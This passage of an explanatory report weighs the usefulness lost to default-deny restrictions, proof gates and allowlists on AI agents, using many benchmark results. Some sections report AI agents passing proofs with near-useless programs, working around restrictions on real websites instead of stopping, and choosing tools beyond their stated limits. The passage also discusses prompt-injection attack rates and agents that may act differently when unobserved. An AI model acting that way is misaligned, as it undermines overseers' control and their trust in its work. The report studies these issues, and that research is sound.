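  ensures   every element of a is ≤ result
  ensures   some element of a equals result

  m := a[0];  i := 1
  while i < n
    invariant  1 ≤ i ≤ n
    invariant  every one of a[0] ... a[i-1] is ≤ m
    invariant  one of a[0] ... a[i-1] equals m
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i]
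    i := i + 1
  return m
```

The first three lines after the name are the specification. They state what the input must satisfy and what the result must satisfy. The invariants belong to the proof, and each is a claim that holds whenever the loop is about to test whether to continue. The checker has to confirm four things:

1. The invariants hold at the start. Only `a[0]` has been examined, and `m` equals it.
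2. Each pass preserves them. If `a[i]` is larger than `m`, it becomes the new `m` and exceeds everything before it. Otherwise `m` is still the largest.
3. The invariants imply the specification when the loop ends. At that point `i` equals `n`, so the claims about the elements examined so far cover the whole list.
4. The loop ends, because `n − i` falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero.

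If the author forgets the second `ensures` line, a useless program that always returns the largest number the machine can store will pass with a valid proof.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case with the same structure. A plotting library cut off the top of some histograms because it miscalculated the box around the data. The paper's specification requires the box to contain every point and each side to touch one. Without the second condition, an enormous box would count as a correct repair.

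### How often AI systems can write code and prove it

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, mathematical libraries and earlier tests. For each specification, the AI model had to write a program and a proof that the program met it. On most tasks the model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The researchers blocked known ways of cheating, such as telling the checker to assume a false statement, from which anything can be proved.

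They used three languages and nine models. The results below leave out one large Lean collection with weaker specifications:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures are in the last column, but someone using only one model would have got at most those in the middle column. Some successes also proved less than intended. In a hand-checked sample of successful solutions, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

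The languages differ partly in how much of the proof the author has to write. Dafny and Verus pass the proof obligations to an automatic solver, so the author often has to supply only the invariants. In Lean, the author usually has to write the proof steps. Bursuc and colleagues also suggest that models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it checks Rust code, whose integers have a fixed size. Adding two billion to two billion works in Dafny but overflows a signed 32-bit integer in Rust, so the author must prove that the code never overflows.

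These differences may be shrinking. Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 correct specifications for 500 real software issues and required a proof. The model succeeded on 95.0% with Nagini, a solver-based checker for Python, and on 93.6% with Lean. The tasks differ from those in the 2025 test, so it's unclear from these results how much of the change is due to better models.

VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, gives a more direct comparison over time. The best model in the 2025 test solved 15.3% of them. In *P³* (2026), published in August, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8% with ordinary Lean tools and 74.6% when it planned the program and the proof together. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built on Claude Fable 5 settled all 189 in October. Its task was somewhat easier because the statement to prove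 was fixed in advance and a proof that the statement was false also counted.

Short tasks like these no longer distinguish the best systems. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), ordinary coding agents proved 93 to 100 of 100 statements taken from existing Lean projects. Harder tests still do:

- Ganguly and colleagues translated 2,045 Rust programs into Lean and generated statements about them. Their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, with 30 minutes for each. They had asked for some false statements as well as true ones, so the rest may not all be failures.
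- Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, tested whole software projects, 43 in all, with 2,705 specifications between them. The best agent wrote and fully proved 27 of the projects. On the hardest ones it proved no specifications at all.
- *SeVerus* (2026) removed more and more of the existing proof material around a missing proof. For all three models tested, success fell and costs rose as the material disappeared.

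In a large project, one function's proof depends on facts about other functions, and changing a program to make one proof easier can break proofs elsewhere. Ye and colleagues found that agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of proving intermediate results they could reuse.

An agent that is free to choose the program can also pass the proof check with one that doesn't help the user. VERINA's specifications have no speed requirement, and *P³* notes that agents sometimes satisfied them with programs that take exponential time. Those programs would be correct but too slow for all but small inputs.

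### Proved and unproved code on the same tasks

Two of the tests measured success with and without proof on the same tasks:

| Test and model | Specification | Without proof | With proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriContest, GPT-5.5 | Written by the model | 97.5% | 6.8% |
| SWE-Proof, Claude Opus 4.8 | Written by the model | 85.0% | 84.0% to 85.4% |
| SWE-Proof, Claude Opus 4.8 | Correct one supplied | 94.0% to 96.2% | 93.6% to 95.0% |

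The first row comes from Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026). *VeriContest* used 1,006 competitive-programming problems. The loss of about 91 points is so large partly because the model had one attempt and couldn't run the checker. Even when given a correct program and specification, GPT-5.5 produced an acceptable proof only 13.8% of the time. On a subset of 200 problems, that rose to 48.5% when it could revise the proof up to ten times using the checker's messages. The proofs were also long, with a median of 94 lines for 33 lines of code.

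SWE-Proof's agents could use the checker throughout. Under the proof requirement, a repair had to pass hidden tests, and the agent also had to prove a version of the repair written in the checker's language. AI judges had to agree that this version matched the submitted Python code. When the agents had correct specifications, the requirement lowered success by an average of only 0.9 points compared with using the hidden tests alone.

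A strict gate would lose more than that, because it would require a proof about the code that runs. SWE-Proof's proofs are about a model of the changed code and rely on assumptions about the functions that code calls. Ma and colleagues tested those assumptions extensively but did not prove them.

The second row is misleading for another reason. When Ma and colleagues had the model write specifications as a separate exercise, only 56% passed an audit. Most of those that failed correctly described only part of the required behaviour. About half of the repairs that passed the hidden tests came with an inadequate specification. Rejecting those repairs too would cut the success rate from about 85% to about 42%.

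But the 85% baseline is too high. For many of the unproved repairs that passed the tests, AI auditors found an input on which the repair failed and the official one worked. Only 58.2% of tasks had a repair for which the auditors found no such input. Measured against that figure, the loss is about 16 points, although the two audits applied different standards.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in four ordinary programming languages. A task counted as a success only if the model's own specification covered every requirement and the checker accepted the program. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 30% of tasks in C, 65% in Java, 68% in Rust and 76% in Python. When the model was given correct specifications, the checker accepted between 87% and 98% of its programs, depending on the language. C's low score therefore comes largely from the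 specifications, which must cover details such as which parts of memory a function may change.

More complete specifications can also make a program harder to prove. When Qian and colleagues had Kimi K2.7 Code list the requirements before writing Rust specifications, average coverage rose from 70% to 76%, but accepted programs fell from 91 in 100 to 60. An organisation that judged its gate by acceptance rate alone would prefer the less complete specifications.

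### How far the price of a proof has fallen

Before AI systems could write proofs, only a few projects had the resources to write them. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 9,000 lines of C whose developers completed its main proof in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools for it, or one working day per person for about every two lines of code.

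Large proofs in mathematics were similarly slow. Fifteen people took six years to produce a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). An AI-assisted team proved that theorem and three others in about seven months, finishing in August 2026.

The theorem is one part of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced a computer-checked proof of the entire classification in 24 days. The proof is 43.1 million lines of Lean. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems that the work exposed in the published record.

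A month and a half earlier, dozens of Claude agents had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A mathematician had a five-year grant to work on the same task, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long and took about six billion output tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the output would cost about $150,000, not counting the text the agents read. The saving in time is therefore clearer than the saving in money, at least for a project of this size.

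*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that takes hours to write a distributed key-value store, a simple database spread over several machines, along with a proof that it is correct. Earlier work took months.

### Why a theorem is easier to specify than a program

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's main mathematical library already contained this statement, and software confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that statement. People could then trust millions of lines of proof without reading them.

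A program's specification is rarely so short or so settled. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines, almost as many as the program it describes. Experts reviewed each one, but automatic tests still found 60 with incomplete conditions on the result. For example, the specification for a function that finds the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list allowed the positions −9 and −8, which don't exist.

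Mathematicians can keep using a theorem once it has been proved, however long the proof is, but a company may change its software every week, and each change may require new specifications and proofs. Making proofs easier to produce removes part of that burden, but someone still has to decide what the changed program should do.

For many useful tasks, nobody can write a complete specification. A user may ask an agent to make a website more inviting or summarise a long discussion fairly, and will recognise a good result without being able to define one. Ma and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they applied their method to 266 larger Python tasks. They couldn't specify 22 of them (8.3%), mostly because the official solution only renamed or moved code, which changed nothing a specification could describe. All 266 tasks already had a known solution and automatic tests, so the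 share that can't be specified would probably be higher for ordinary office work.

### Proving only that a program is safe

A gate can accept a program without proof that it does its whole job. Proof-carrying code required proof only that the program obeyed the kernel's safety policy. A packet filter could discard the wrong traffic and still pass, as long as it used only the memory it was allowed to use.

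For the function above, a memory-safety policy would require only that `i` be at least 0 and less than `n` whenever the program reads `a[i]`. The loop condition already ensures that `i` is less than `n`, and `i` starts at 1 and only increases. The proof no longer needs the two invariants about the largest element. A function that returned the smallest number would also pass, so the user would still have to test whether the program does what it should.

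A limited policy also removes the need to write a specification for each task, because one policy can cover every program on a machine, including one that redesigns a website. Such a policy should reduce usefulness much less than a gate that requires full correctness, but none of the benchmarks above measured the loss.

A sandbox can enforce some of the limited gate's policies with less work, such as a rule that a program may write only to its workspace. A proof is worth the extra work when run-time checks would be too slow, as with packet filters, or when stopping a program halfway would itself do damage, as it might in an aircraft's flight controls. A proof can also cover properties that a sandbox can't easily check, such as whether a program's output reveals anything about a password.

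A proof or sandbox can enforce a property only if someone has defined it. A rule that an agent may delete only its user's records is easy to define if the database lists each record's owner. But defining a rule that the agent's emails must not mislead anyone would require a model of what the recipients already believe, and Tegmark and Omohundro's proof requirement would block every email until someone built that model.

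## Whether the cost falls or rises as systems become more capable

AI systems have become much better at writing proofs, so a gate that requires proofs now rejects less correct code than it did in 2025. Other default-deny restrictions won't necessarily reduce usefulness less as systems improve. Under the loss formula, greater skill reduces the loss from detours but can increase the loss from tasks the restriction makes impossible, so the overall change depends largely on how much of the work those tasks make up.

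### Coding agents of different strength

The most direct evidence comes from Boundary-Bench's 12 bundles. On the 82 tasks that remained possible under the restrictions, the two bundles with the highest unrestricted success, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, lost 3.2 and 2.4 percentage points, while the two with the lowest, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.7 Max, lost 10.9 and 11.8. Across all 12, the correlation between unrestricted success and loss is −0.63, so stronger bundles tended to lose less. But with so few bundles, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.88 to −0.08.

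Measuring the loss in percentage points understates it for weak bundles, because they have fewer successes to lose. As a share of unrestricted successes, the loss ranges from 3% for Grok 4.5 to 21% for Qwen3.7 Max, and the correlation strengthens to −0.78. The same distortion appears when Davidovich and colleagues run GPT-5.6 Luna with two harnesses. On all 89 tasks, the restrictions lowered its success rate from 71.9% to 53.9% with Codex and from 34.5% to 25.5% with Grok Build. The drop with Grok Build is half as large in points, but each drop is about a quarter of the unrestricted successes.

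The harness also affects the loss, so it is safer to compare bundles that use the same harness. Among the Codex bundles, the loss on possible tasks rose as the models got weaker, from 3.2 points for Sol to 9.7 for Terra and 12.2 for Luna. On Terminus-2, the two stronger models lost slightly more than the two weaker ones.

Bundles with the same harness and nearly the same success rate without restrictions can still lose different amounts when restricted. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both ran on Claude Code and completed 72% to 73% of the possible tasks without restrictions. Under the restrictions, Opus 4.8 lost 4.1 points and Sonnet 5 lost 13.5, a difference of about three standard errors. An unrestricted score evidently doesn't measure everything that helps an agent work around a block.

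### Separating foreclosed tasks from detours

The restrictions foreclosed the other seven tasks in Boundary-Bench. Counting successful runs separately for these tasks and the rest shows how much each group contributed to a bundle's loss. Every bundle made 267 runs at each level. Without restrictions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 224 runs, including all 21 on the foreclosed tasks. At the strictest level it succeeded in 198, including 3 on those tasks. It therefore lost 18 successes (6.7 percentage points) to foreclosure and 8 (3.0 points) to detours.

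The table gives the same calculation for every bundle:

| Harness | Model | Unrestricted success | Lost to foreclosure, points | Lost on detours, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 6.7 | 5.6 |
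| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Grok Build | Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Terminus-2 | GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| Terminus-2 | Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| Terminus-2 | MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| Terminus-2 | Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 5.6 | 10.9 |

Detours account for most of the difference between bundles. Foreclosure makes up about a third of Qwen3.7 Max's loss but more than two-thirds of Sol's, so Sol, the stronger bundle, has much less to gain from becoming more skilled.

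Losing seven of 89 tasks can lower a model's score by at most 7.9 points. Sol, Terra, Luna and Opus 4.8 completed every unrestricted run of those seven tasks, so greater skill can't increase their loss from foreclosure. The three GPT-5.6 models lost less than 7.9 points only because each passed three restricted runs, presumably by submitting the memorised answer to the Hugging Face task.

Grok 4.5's results are harder to explain. It passed five restricted runs across the seven tasks, and a memorised answer to one task can account for at most three of those passes, since each task was run three times. Either another checker accepted work it should have rejected, or one of the other six tasks has a permitted solution. Calling a task foreclosed means judging that no agent could solve it within the restrictions, and a more resourceful agent may occasionally prove that judgement wrong.

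### A read-only rule that hurt larger models most

When a restriction rules out a large share of the work, that foreclosure can affect the result more than any other factor. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models with a default-deny checker that compares each proposed action with formal rules. In one experiment, the agents could read the customer's own records and public data but couldn't change anything. The harmless tasks came from seven fields, including travel, finance and medicine, and many required the agent to change something.

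| Model size, billions of parameters | Success without the checker | Success with read-only access | Loss in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.2% | 10.3% | 9.9 | 49% |
| 2 | 31.9% | 11.3% | 20.6 | 65% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 11.7% | 48.1 | 80% |
| 9 | 67.4% | 12.8% | 54.6 | 81% |
| 27 | 74.9% | 18.1% | 56.8 | 76% |

From the smallest model to the largest, success rose by about 55 points without restrictions but by only 8 with read-only access. The smallest model lost little when the checker blocked the forbidden tasks because it would have failed most of them anyway. In telecoms, where the harmless tasks rarely needed a change, success was about 75% with or without the checker, so the checking itself did little harm and the loss came from the missing permissions.

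In this experiment nobody could approve a change, so a company that let its customers confirm changes would lose much less usefulness. Sankar and colleagues also ran the checker on simulated customer service, where an agent could often satisfy the rules by looking something up or asking the customer to confirm. With the checker explaining each refusal, overall success went from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference within the noise. The effect did not change steadily with model size, ranging from a loss of 6.5 points for the largest model to a gain of 4.4 for the second smallest.

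### What agents do after a block

The claim that small models rarely recover from a block comes mainly from *The Verifier Tax*. Sah and colleagues tested models with 9 and 20 billion parameters and reported recovery rates between nearly zero and about 21%. But these models did poorly even without rejections. They succeeded in 21.3% of runs with no rejection or technical error, and in 18.7% of runs with a rejection but no technical error. The rejections can therefore explain only a small part of the failures, unless they happened mostly on easier tasks.

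More attempts didn't help much. In 28 runs, the checker rejected three proposals in a row, each time for the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may recover differently, and two models from different developers can't show a trend with size.

Sankar and colleagues' customer-service test covers a wider range of model sizes. They counted a recovery when the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the refused action. With explanations, the smallest model recovered 2% of its refused actions, the next 13%, and the three largest between 17% and 29%, in no clear order. The larger models also attempted fewer forbidden actions. The smallest had 276 different actions refused and the largest had 58. Larger models may therefore save more work by avoiding blocks than by recovering from them.

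Even a strong model can fail when only a long route to a solution remains. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) gave agents a large collection of tools and blocked some of the routes to a solution. GPT-5.4 scored around 30% in the standard blocked setting but only slightly above 10% when the longest route was the only one left. Accuracy also dropped for other models, though the stronger ones started from a higher level.

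Web agents have similar trouble. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models on 855 tasks in which something like a paywall or a dead link could block the page the user had asked for. Average success fell from 89.4% to 43.7% when the page was blocked. Part of that fall came from tasks that had no legitimate alternative route, where the correct response was to say so. Agents often kept retrying instead, or accepted a page that only looked like the right one.

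These barriers were not security rules, but getting past them legitimately takes much the same skill as working within such rules. Boundary-Bench may have been an easier test of that skill, since nearly everything on a blocked site had an equivalent on a permitted one. Its best bundles lost little to detours, but they might lose more under an allowlist with fewer substitutes.

### An older and a newer model under the same gate

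Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 under a gate that approves each action separately and issues a short-lived permission for it. They wrote the rules in advance from descriptions of the tools and tasks. On AgentDojo without attacks, the gate lowered success by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another prompt-injection test, GPT-5.4 lost less than GPT-4o, 5.9 points compared with 11.7.

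These differences are too small to show a trend in either direction. Each model attempted the 97 AgentDojo tasks and the 51 tasks in the InjecAgent comparison once with the gate and once without. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed three fewer tasks with the gate and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer. On InjecAgent, GPT-4o completed six fewer and GPT-5.4 completed three fewer. A second run could easily change which model lost more tasks on either benchmark.

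The experiment also varied capability less than the model names suggest. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. Under attack and without the gate, it completed 75.7% of AgentDojo's user tasks, while GPT-4o completed 73.6%. It did slightly worse than GPT-4o on InjecAgent.

### When the work outgrows the allowlist

All these tests keep the tasks fixed, but people give more capable systems different work. A ban on payments barely reduces the usefulness of an assistant that can only summarise email. If a later model could run a small company's accounts, the same ban would block much of that work. In the loss formula, f would rise even though the rule was no stricter.

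Longer tasks can have the same effect. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Suppose each hour's worth of work has a 2% chance of needing something that isn't on the allowlist and has no substitute. The restriction then blocks 2% of one-hour tasks, 15% of eight-hour tasks and 42% of 27-hour tasks.

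To keep f at 2% for the longest of these tasks, such gaps in the allowlist would have to become about 27 times rarer. METR finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If users' tasks lengthened at that rate, whoever maintains the list would have to halve the rate of gaps every 3.6 months to hold f steady. The problem is probably milder in practice, because a permission added for one task also helps with later ones, and a long task may need the same missing permission many times.

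Longer tasks can also need more approvals, but a task that is twice as long and needs twice as many gets twice as much work done, so the attention needed per hour of work stays the same. Waiting is the larger problem, because an agent that could work alone for a day can't do so if it has to stop for approval every few minutes.

Some of the added capability comes from running several agents at once. In Gregory and colleagues' simulation of label creep, increasing the team from 5 agents to 20 reduced the share of calls affected by sensitive labels when each task had 20 tool calls, 10 of them sensitive. Each agent had a separate context, so a label picked up by one didn't automatically reach the others. But if every agent can message every other, the number of links to monitor grows from 10 to 190.

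The simulation also supports the concern about longer tasks. As Gregory and colleagues raised the number of calls from 4 to 20, poorly connected teams spread labels further beyond the minimum that the task required. Better connections would avoid this but would require more monitoring. The simulation can't show whether more skilled agents would handle the labels better.

### Whether stronger systems need tighter limits

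The cost could also rise because developers tighten the restriction. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of that suspension's cost. A full estimate would include the evaluations it couldn't run, the labour of building imitation websites, and any problems it missed because the imitations were unrealistic. Greater capability isn't the only reason for such a step. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), one incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

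Attacks succeed more often against some stronger models and less often against others. In Sankar and colleagues' tests without the checker, the success rate of direct attacks rose from 46.7% with the smallest model to 74.4% with the 9-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the weakest models couldn't carry out an attacker's instructions. It fell to 40.3% with the largest model, which came from a later release. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also found that attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 than against GPT-4o. These rates don't measure damage, and a stronger agent with wider access may do more harm each time an attack succeeds.

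If stronger models reliably respected limits that they had only been told about, developers could replace some enforced restrictions with instructions. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models respected such limits when handling requests about email, online shopping and files. In one test, the model chose from 20 "skills", which are written guides to types of job, and had to pick the narrowest one that was adequate. In another, it received a skill with its limits written out and had to choose tools for the job.

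Every model failed on between 35.5% and 52.7% of skill choices and between 45.2% and 66.6% of tool choices. When a broader tool was more convenient, every model failed at least 75% of the time.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models do not reliably show more restraint. For tool choices, though, their failure rate includes empty or unreadable answers, which aren't attempts to exceed a limit. Separating the two gives a more encouraging comparison:

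| Smaller and larger model | Failed skill choices | Chose unnecessary tools | Gave no usable tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 | 45.5%, 52.7% | 58.8%, 43.8% | 0.5%, 22.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.3%, 35.5% | 56.0%, 47.2% | 0.8%, 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1-Pro | 43.7%, 41.2% | 61.2%, 47.8% | 0.0%, 1.4% |

In all three model families, the larger model chose unnecessary tools less often, but still did so on 44% to 48% of requests. Some of those choices may have been harmless, because the test counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as unnecessary. The models also only named tools and did not use them. Li and colleagues recommend enforcing permissions outside the model, which seems right because these rates are far too high to rely on instructions alone.

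A capable agent may also look for ways around an enforced rule. Anthropic's report is better evidence of this than *The Verifier Tax*, in which Sah and colleagues found that their small models usually stalled or repeated themselves. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* overstates those results when it interprets them as evidence that blocked agents search for another plan that bypasses the check. Such workarounds give developers a reason to write rules about whole plans as well as single actions, and those rules may block more harmless work.

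### Competition from unrestricted agents

Even if a restriction reduces usefulness by a constant amount, it may not last if competitors don't apply it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only give people information or advice. Waiting for a person slows a system down. A system that acts for itself can also choose what data to gather and which experiments to try, so it may learn faster. Owners of restricted systems therefore have an incentive to remove the restrictions.

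A default-deny agent falls between Branwen's two types, because it can act freely within its permissions. The argument still applies to the actions it isn't permitted to take. In Brorholt and colleagues' work on shields, agents that explored only permitted actions sometimes missed better routes, which gives some support to the point about learning. The many Claude Code sessions run with permission checks bypassed suggest that users also remove restrictions when they can.

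Boundary-Bench gives an idea of how large the competitive disadvantage might be. At the strictest level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.2% of all 89 tasks, a higher share than six of the other 11 bundles completed with no restrictions. A company with a strong restricted agent could therefore outperform a rival with a weaker unrestricted one. But the rival can usually buy the same model, and without restrictions Sol completed 83.9% of the tasks and cost about 23% less.

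The pressure this creates depends on who sets the rule. A company that restricts its own agents bears the whole disadvantage, while a law that binds every company in a market puts none of them behind the others there. Waymo had a commercial reason to keep driving on California's freeways in November 2026, but it couldn't legally do so without a driver. Companies bound by such a law could still face competition from places with looser rules, or competition could lead them to lobby for weaker ones.

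### Widening permissions with evidence

A restriction can loosen over time. Adaptive shields loosen as measurements come in, and Waymo gained access to freeways, at least for a time, after years of testing. For software agents, a second AI model can review actions that the rules don't settle. *Kairos* (2026) tested such a design on AgentDojo. Agents completed 42.7% of harmless tasks when the system refused every unsettled action and 85.1% when the second model reviewed those actions, with no measurable increase in successful attacks.

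Better reviewers may further reduce the loss of usefulness. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compared an older 7-billion-parameter reviewer with a newer 35-billion-parameter one, using the same instructions. Agents completed 70.5% of harmless tasks with the older reviewer and 82.0% with the newer one. Some of that gain came from leniency, since the share of attacks blocked fell from 81.6% to 75.5%. On one set of office tasks, however, the newer reviewer allowed more harmless work and blocked 96.8% of attacks, compared with 53.7% for the older one.

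Another option is to give a blocked agent a safe way to continue. In one example from *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), an agent had to combine data from a database, but the permission checks were incomplete. A plain block prevented the unsafe action but left the task unfinished. With guidance, the agent completed the checks and used a restricted, read-only view of the data. Such guidance substantially improved safe completion for some models but not all.

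Developers need evidence to widen an agent's permissions, and a strict rule can prevent them from collecting it. An agent that is not allowed to make payments builds up no record of making them safely. Developers can test it with simulated accounts or have a person approve each payment for a trial period, but these tests are less informative if the agent behaves differently when nobody is checking. If capabilities improve faster than developers can gather evidence, permissions will fall further behind what the systems can do.

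### When unrestricted use isn't a real option

The right baseline is still what the operator would use without the restriction. A bank that would never let an agent run as root on its servers might use a weaker model or its own staff, rather than Sol with root access. Against that baseline, a more capable model can make the restricted agent more valuable to the bank even as the gap between restricted and unrestricted performance widens.

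This argument is easy to abuse, because a company could call any unrestricted system unsafe and report a cost of zero. The argument therefore needs evidence of how often the unrestricted system causes harm and how much of that harm the restriction prevents. Suppose an unrestricted agent would cause one serious accident per 1,000 tasks, and a restriction that prevents it lowers the success rate by 9.7 percentage points, as Boundary-Bench's restriction did for Sol. Each accident prevented then means 97 fewer successful tasks, so the restriction is worthwhile if the accident would do more damage than those 97 successes are worth.

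As agents become more capable, both the value of their work and the damage they can do are likely to grow. If the potential damage grows faster, a restriction can become more worthwhile even as it blocks more useful work.
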